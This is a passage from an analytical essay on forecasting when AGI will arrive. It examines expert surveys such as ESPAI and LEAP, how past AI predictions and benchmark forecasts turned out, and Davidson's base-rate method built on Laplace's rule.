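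He makes a stronger case that analysts should show how widely researchers disagree. In his combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Researchers don't seem to realize how much they disagree. When Grace's team asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "Not much" and only 10% said "A lot". But when people estimated how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

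A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average answer, but it doesn't reduce disagreement among researchers. The published chart has a narrow confidence band around the average curve, and the band is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied, not because researchers' views converged.

Adamczewski acknowledges that the answers depend so much on wording that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. The purist has a good case about any single date, because reasonable choices about the question and the pooling method move the year when the forecast reaches 50% from about 2040 to beyond 2110. The data don't show which choice is right.

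### A smaller panel of chosen experts

The Forecasting Research Institute picked AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), rather than writing to everyone who publishes. It questions them every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so the institute can compare the groups. It also asks participants to explain their forecasts.

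In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

To find a median that doesn't assume AGI arrives this century, one can multiply the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8.

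| By the end of | If most panellists agree before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the unconditional median falls around 2057, about seven years later than the often-quoted 2050.

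This is only a rough figure, because the two medians may come from different people. In a panel of three, for example, one member might answer 50% and 2040, another 80% and 2060, and the third 95% and 2050. The median answers would be 80% and 2050, as in the real panel, but no member gave both. The first member doesn't reach an overall 50% chance until the end of the century, the second reaches it some years after 2060, and the third soon after 2050. The middle date is the second member's, so multiplying the medians would give a date that is too early. With other answers, it could be too late. The institute could avoid the problem by calculating each person's unconditional median first and then taking the median of those.

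An earlier result from the panel shows how easily reporting can change what a forecast means. The first version of the institute's 2025 report put the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23%. In this scenario AI would, among other things, write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out, the 23% was a predicted share of votes, because the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress", over "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of the world at the end of 2030.

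Two panellists could both answer 23% and mean different things. One might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone votes for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The other might be sure that the picture will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid". The first gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning the vote and the second gives it almost none, so readers cannot work out that probability from the answers. A vote for "rapid" in 2030 will also mean only that the panellist thinks it fits better than the alternatives, so some of the listed achievements may not have happened. The institute corrected the report in November 2025, and it now describes the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the scenario.

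The AGI question doesn't have this fault. It also refers to the panel's future opinion, but it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, so an answer of 80% is a probability.

A carefully chosen panel can still disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues report that, in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

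### Whom to ask

Who is surveyed can affect the answer as much as how the question is worded. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Some of that second gap must come from differences between the jobs, since AI is better at programming than at plumbing, but both groups were asked the same question about Nobel-level discoveries.

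Anthropic's staff see models before the public does, which gives them an advantage in forecasting. But they also chose to work at a company that expects very rapid progress, and many of them will gain financially if it comes. A survey can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of who takes such a job.

Specialists also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI could eventually improve itself, but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The sample is too small to show how large that divide is across the field, but the interviews suggest that an organizer could shift a panel's forecast by inviting more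 people from one side.

ESPAI avoids that problem by inviting everyone who has published at the chosen venues. But this means a student with one co-authored paper counts as much as the head of a large laboratory, and researchers who work in secret and don't publish aren't invited. Sarma and colleagues add that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, since optimists are more likely to enter it. Neither approach gives a neutral sample of "the experts", because nobody has established which kind of expertise helps in predicting when AGI will arrive.

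### What surveys measure well

Surveys are a good way to find out what a group believes, which can matter even if its beliefs about when AGI will arrive are unreliable. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable and calls them rough estimates, but she still thinks they are worth asking for. People used to claim that nobody who works on AI was worried that it might cause human extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. Likewise, a government that plans on AGI being a century away can learn from a survey that many researchers disagree, although this doesn't show that the researchers are right.

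The surveys can also show whether opinion is moving. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so the effects of wording should be similar in each survey and largely cancel out when the results are compared. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24. Even the 2023 respondents who were asked the question in the form that produces later dates gave 34 years, less than the combined figure for 2022. The FAOL date also moved earlier. We can therefore be fairly confident that researchers' timelines shortened that year, even though we don't know whether 2040, 2047 or 2116 best represents their views.

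Randomly assigning questions is also valuable because it lets ESPAI test how much the form of a question affects the answer. Most published forecasts come from one person answering one question in one form, so there is no way to measure that effect. Other forecasts of AGI may well share the inconsistencies that ESPAI found, and it would be unfair to trust ESPAI less than an individual forecaster's date merely because its inconsistencies are visible.

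Finally, surveys leave a dated record of precise predictions, including many about events much nearer than AGI. ESPAI asked about 39 tasks, such as building a payment website from scratch and folding laundry, and respondents expected most of them to be feasible within ten years. People can check these forecasts as the dates pass. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked several groups' recent predictions and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

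## How have past predictions about AI turned out?

Todd's finding contrasts with an older pattern. For decades, the best-known predictions about AI were dates for human-level machines, and those dates passed without one. Since about 2019, forecasters have also made precise predictions about nearer events, such as test scores and company revenues, and most of their errors have been underestimates.

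### Early dates for human-level AI

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass for human about 30% of the time in the conversational test that bears his name. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. (Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.)

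Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a much larger set of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

An old joke says that AI is always about twenty years away, soon enough to seem important but too far off for anyone to hold the predictor to it. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this in their data. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data suggested experts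 were any better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. They also found that only 12 of 55 predictors chose a date within five years of their own expected death, so they rejected the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reported that errors in the analysis behind these results cast doubt on the similarity between experts and non-experts. It added that journalists' predictions might resemble experts' because journalists get their dates from experts. The samples are also small, with 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other. The five-point gap between 34% and 39% therefore has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the analysis could have missed a substantial difference.

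AI Impacts thought that published dates lean early. It guessed that optimism among AI researchers might shift the median earlier by around two decades, and that the greater likelihood of near dates being published might shift it by less than a decade. It still thought the spread of predictions could be fairly informative, even though most of the individual dates must be wrong.

A more basic problem with judging forecasters by their failed AGI dates is that, until AGI arrives, only dates that were too early can fail. Simon's prediction failed in 1985, but someone who said in 1965 that AI would take until 2200 can't be proved wrong yet, however poor the reasoning. A list of failures would therefore contain only dates that were too early, even if forecasts were too late just as often. The old record is good evidence that eminent researchers can be confidently wrong about AI by decades, but much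 weaker evidence that forecasts of AGI are usually too early.

### Test scores

Forecasters get much quicker feedback on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the forecasts on the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction, and the combined forecasts were only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the range of possible answers.

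The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022, produced a much larger underestimate. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and had incentives to be accurate and persuasive. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

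By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
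| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events were related because language models improved faster than expected, which pushed up every score at once. Multiplying the probabilities as if the events were unrelated gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which makes both groups' forecasts look worse than they were. A forecaster who gave fast progress a 10% chance, and expected all four results if it happened, would have given the whole set a chance of nearly 10%. The table is best read as one large surprise, and the experts were less surprised than the superforecasters.

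The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Participants also overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Participants expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. The typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, though the institute notes that many questions suited such rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

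A group with very different expectations predicted benchmark scores more accurately. Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, to make forecasts for 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI describes most of them as having some experience in AI but being fairly junior. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

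| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
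| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The RE-Bench forecasts were about right, although AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) had called them bullish because they implied that AI would close most of the gap to the best human performance within a year.

These forecasters had an easier task than the tournament's participants because they were predicting only one year ahead. OpenAI also announced its model o3 while the survey was open, which showed some of them how quickly scores were rising. Their biggest miss was on Cybench. Epoch read the few dozen explanations respondents wrote and found that some had based their forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

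Members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, forecast benchmark scores that were much too low. Todd, who joined in August 2025, was more optimistic than most, predicting a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters or the public. AI reached 53% a year before that. The AI Digest's respondents predicted FrontierMath's 2025 result almost exactly, in a survey that opened about eight months before Todd made his forecast, so better information can't explain why they were more accurate. They seem to have done better because they gave more weight to recent growth.

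The panel also expected time horizons to grow too slowly. An 80% time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When LEAP asked about it on 20 April 2026, the longest that the evaluation group METR had measured was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

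Todd reviewed 18 months of such forecasts and judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He gives two reasons for his own errors. First, progress had sped up during 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he thought in percentage points. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 8% a year later, while continued doubling gives 16%. Low scores on a new benchmark often grow more like the doubling pattern until they approach 100%, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he allowed for this.

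### Mathematics

The largest misses were about mathematics. In December 2024 the newest ESPAI survey asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median of 60% for 2040.

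An internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The system proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents worked in parallel and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

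The agents' proof depends on a strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had used it to produce a breakdown in related equations but hadn't managed to do so with a smooth outside force on the fluid, which the prize problem requires.

A second Millennium problem was solved in November, when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with AI and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

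The researchers' median forecast was almost thirty years, but the actual wait was 21 months. A 10% forecast for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1, though a single event can't show that 10% was unreasonable. Todd's own forecast was even lower, at 7%. He had assumed that having a new idea would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath.

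In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why it is hard to predict when AI will arrive. They distinguished "grind", which needs a fairly predictable amount of labour and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved, and Armstrong and Sotala thought the hypothesis was old enough that a proof was probably not imminent. The proof came 14 years later. This supports their advice to put wide error bars on any forecast that depends on insight, but the error bars have to extend towards earlier dates too. The proof also raises the possibility that AI can turn some problems of insight into problems of grind, which are easier to forecast. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars.

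### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The error was partly due to the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for that December was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch also found that many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

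Forecasts of AI revenue were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid technical progress, projected only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. Todd may have overcorrected, since he now suspects that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 is too high.

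Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right. This success is only weak evidence of forecasting skill, because someone who knew nothing about AI would have predicted the same, and GDP rarely moves much in eighteen months. It does count against anyone who was sure that better test scores would quickly transform the economy. LEAP's panellists somewhat underestimated everyday use. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

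The AI Digest's respondents, by contrast, expected more public concern about technology than there was. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch thinks the respondents may have overestimated how much other people care about a technology they themselves follow closely.

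The respondents' forecasts of risk were mixed in accuracy. OpenAI publishes ratings of how dangerous its models are, and the median respondent correctly thought it more likely than not that the company would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", but OpenAI did so. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent a new threat, but under OpenAI's rules a model could also qualify by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one.

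### Predictions that were too fast

Some people did expect too much too soon, and several of them run AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had graded five of its twelve predictions and judged only one correct, the gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was an older prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

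Todd judges the company leaders much less harshly than the Ledger does. He thinks they were mostly a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible because the Ledger marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, while Todd considers the size of the delay. A prediction that comes true nine months late therefore counts as a miss in the Ledger, just like one that never comes true. That delay matters to somebody deciding whether to hire programmers next spring, but it is trivial to somebody asking whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

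*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its own measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. That is a modest error for such an aggressive scenario. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

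This doesn't mean that company leaders are generally the best forecasters. Todd's rule of thumb comes from a period in which AI progress sped up, which made whoever was most optimistic at the start look good. The same people would have looked foolish in a slowdown, as Simon did. They also have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, so they might well have made the same forecasts whatever the evidence.

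### Which predictions get counted

A list of hits and misses can support almost any conclusion, depending on who compiles it. The Ledger logs predictions that attracted attention, and bold claims attract more than careful ones, so it would probably show a poor record even if most AI forecasts were good. Todd relies heavily on his own forecasts and LEAP's. He is frank about his misses, but he has a stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and critics accused him of believing industry hype.

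Timing also skews the count, because a forecast that was too slow is exposed as soon as AI reaches the predicted level, while one that was too fast can't be counted as wrong until its date arrives. Todd was writing in October 2026 about many forecasts for the end of that year. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro had already passed the predictions, so he could count those as misses, but his high revenue forecast was still open. Similarly, the ESPAI respondents' date of 2054 is famous because the event came almost thirty years early. If they had said 2030 for something that will take until 2060, nobody could know yet that they were wrong.

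The old and new records are biased in opposite directions, because lists of failed AGI dates can include only forecasts that were too early, while lists of milestones that have already happened favour forecasts that were too late.

The fairest evidence comes from questions set in advance that all resolved at the same time. The AI Digest's survey meets that standard, and its respondents guessed too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but too high on SWE-Bench and public concern. However, they were unusually optimistic about AI to begin with. The tournament's participants were a broader group, and the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY greatly surprised them. Most forecasters probably underestimated AI's abilities between 2022 and 2026, but by less than the most famous examples suggest.

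### From benchmarks to AGI dates

In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. Epoch found that the later group did slightly better, by a margin that chance could easily explain. This is only a partial test of whether people who expect AGI soon have been proved right.

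The comparison covered a narrow range of timelines. Because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, those in the "later" group were mostly people who expected it in the 2030s, and hardly anyone thought it would take until 2060. We therefore can't tell from this result whether people with very long timelines would have predicted 2025 equally well.

Someone who forecasts benchmark scores accurately might still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmarks mean. Someone in Erdil's position can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off, because test problems are clearly defined and give quick feedback, and most jobs are not like that. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of seven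 self-contained research problems, whereas a real AI laboratory has millions of lines of code and many projects running at the same time.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and then a benchmark score rises sharply. How much the forecaster should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the rise was if AGI will arrive by 2040 than if it won't.

| Chance of the rise if AGI comes by 2040 | Chance of the rise if it comes later | New probability of AGI by 2040 |
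|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 55% |
| 60% | 30% | 67% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% |

(The new probability in the top row is 0.5 × 0.6 divided by the total chance of a rise, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5.) If a view like Erdil's allows for rapid benchmark gains, the top row is the most realistic, and even a spectacular result should change the forecaster's probability only slightly. The bottom row applies to someone who denied that AI could make such progress at all. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that position, but weak evidence about whether AI can run a hospital. They should have shortened the timelines of anyone who expected AGI to be late because they thought AI couldn't have original ideas.

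The institute also compared each persuasion tournament participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found almost no correlation. The most accurate quarter of forecasters didn't hold noticeably different views from the least accurate. The analysis was about risks and not AGI dates, but it casts doubt on using short-range scores to pick out the best long-range forecasters.

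The tournament's two groups did disagree about AGI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their median dates for an AI that could pass a demanding conversation test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The experts had also been less wrong about the benchmarks, which is a weak reason to prefer their date, because the benchmark results amounted to roughly one surprise and only nine AI experts gave a date.

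The superforecasters' views on AGI weren't very stable either. During the tournament, their median forecast was about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050. In a survey shortly afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. This stricter definition may explain the difference, but even an accurate record of forecasting benchmark results wouldn't help anyone decide which of the two answers to believe.

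The forecasts of whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists can first be tested directly in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have done so by then, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will get a logarithmic score of 4.6 and the experts 2.4, a large difference in the experts' favour because lower scores are better. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09, so the two groups will score almost the same.

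## Can a date be derived from base rates or from the computing power of the brain?

We can't tell whose AGI date to believe from forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions, so some researchers have tried to derive a date without relying on AI's recent record. The two best-known attempts came from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it takes to produce something like a human mind, and when AI developers will be able to afford it. In 2021 Tom Davidson asked how long other ambitious research projects have taken. Davidson's method is simpler, and almost all of it fits in one formula.

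### A forecast from failure alone

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no higher cost.

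He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a similar puzzle. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

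Each year without AGI counts as a failed trial, and there had been 64 by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021, a 1/67 chance in 2022 if it doesn't arrive in 2021, and so on. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

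Laplace's rule gives unreasonable results when applied in 1956, with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for the first year rises to 92%. Anyone using the rule would also learn far too much from failure. Someone who began with a 20% suspicion that AGI is impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace, would have been 94% sure that it was by 2020, because the rule gives 64 failures in a row only a 1 in 65 chance if AGI is possible.

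Laplace's observer knows only how long the run has lasted. In Open Philanthropy's summary of the work, Davidson compares this to guessing that a building will stand for about another month because it was built a month ago. But we know roughly how long buildings last, and that hard research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

### Adding a guess about difficulty

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/m, then after N failures the chance in the following year is 1/(N + m). Laplace's rule is the special case in which m is 2. The same cancellation as before gives

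chance of AGI within k more years = k/(m − 1 + N + k).

The mathematics is a standard extension of Laplace's. It replaces his flat distribution for the unknown yearly chance of success with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For any fixed yearly chance, the waiting time follows a geometric distribution, as does the number of throws needed to roll a six. Averaging over all the possible yearly chances gives a beta-geometric distribution.

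The table applies the formula with N = 64, first for the 16 years to 2036 and then for the 80 years to 2100. The last column repeats the 2036 calculation after six more years without AGI (N = 70 and k = 10).

| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2100, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% | 6% |
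| 1/300 | 4% | 18% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 7% | 1% |

These figures agree with Davidson's published results for 2036. He favoured a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and would pick 1/300 if he had to choose one number.

The rows differ because of what the forecaster believed in 1956, and the decades since have done little to narrow the differences. Someone who started at 1/300 had only come down to 1/364 by 2021. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is a reason not to put the probability of AGI by 2036 much above 15%, but not a reason to put it below 5%. A lower figure requires other evidence, or a belief from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

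The last column shows that the method leaves out progress in AI. AI systems became much more capable between 2020 and 2026, but the formula treats those years as six more failures. Davidson acknowledges this, and meant his figures as a starting point for other people to adjust based on how good AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Many forecasters, however, consider that adjustment nearly the whole question.

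The distribution also has an extremely long tail. Its median wait is m − 1 + N years, so a forecaster who starts at 1/300 and sees no AGI by 2020 would get a median date of about 2383, which I doubt anyone would defend.

The first-year chance is one of four inputs. Another is the number of "virtual successes", which determines how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of two people who both start at 1/100 and then see a hundred failures. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/200, and with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson mostly used one, as the formula above does, and found that other sensible values changed little. The third input is the year in which to start counting failures. Even starting in 5000 BC has a limited effect if each year is weighted by how fast technology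 was improving. The fourth is what counts as a trial, which matters more.

### Which past cases is AGI like?

Davidson chose the first-year chance by looking at how often comparable things have happened. This requires choosing a set of past cases, called a reference class, and AGI fits many. It is a goal of a well-funded scientific field, a technology that could transform society, and possibly a problem that one deep idea could solve. Each description suggests a different rate, and the data don't determine which is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

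Davidson used four reference classes and gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Such fields have sometimes moved very fast. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 there was an atom bomb. Aircraft went from the first controlled flight to the jumbo jet in under seventy years. Davidson admits that a list of successes is biased, and he used it only to argue that AGI should be given between a 5% and a 50% chance of arriving within the field's first 50 years. The 5% was his own judgement, not a rate calculated from the examples. Putting this range into the formula gives a first-year chance between roughly 1/1,000 and 1/50.

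The second class was technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counted two in the last 10,000 years, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. That rate, one per 5,000 years, would make AGI look very unlikely. But he assumed that such a change is more likely in years when technology is improving quickly, which puts the chance for 1957 between 1/130 and 1/40. This debatable assumption raised the rate by a factor of about 40 to 125. It seems sensible to me, since people in 6000 BC could hardly have invented a steam engine, but two events are too few to test it.

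The other two classes got less weight. The first, other exciting technologies that scientists are working on now, limits the estimate because a forecaster who gives AGI a high chance on such general grounds should give those technologies a high chance too. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post of Davidson's introduction, suggested testing this with mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasting ten years ahead. The second class, notable mathematical conjectures, gave a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. Davidson trusted this class least, and AI has since made it a poor guide even to when conjectures will be resolved.

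The academics who reviewed the report proposed many more reference classes. One reviewer called the report the most serious attempt they had seen at estimating when AGI would arrive, but wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. The same reviewer suspected that ten clever people would think of factors Davidson had missed. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers whose readers have to search for them.

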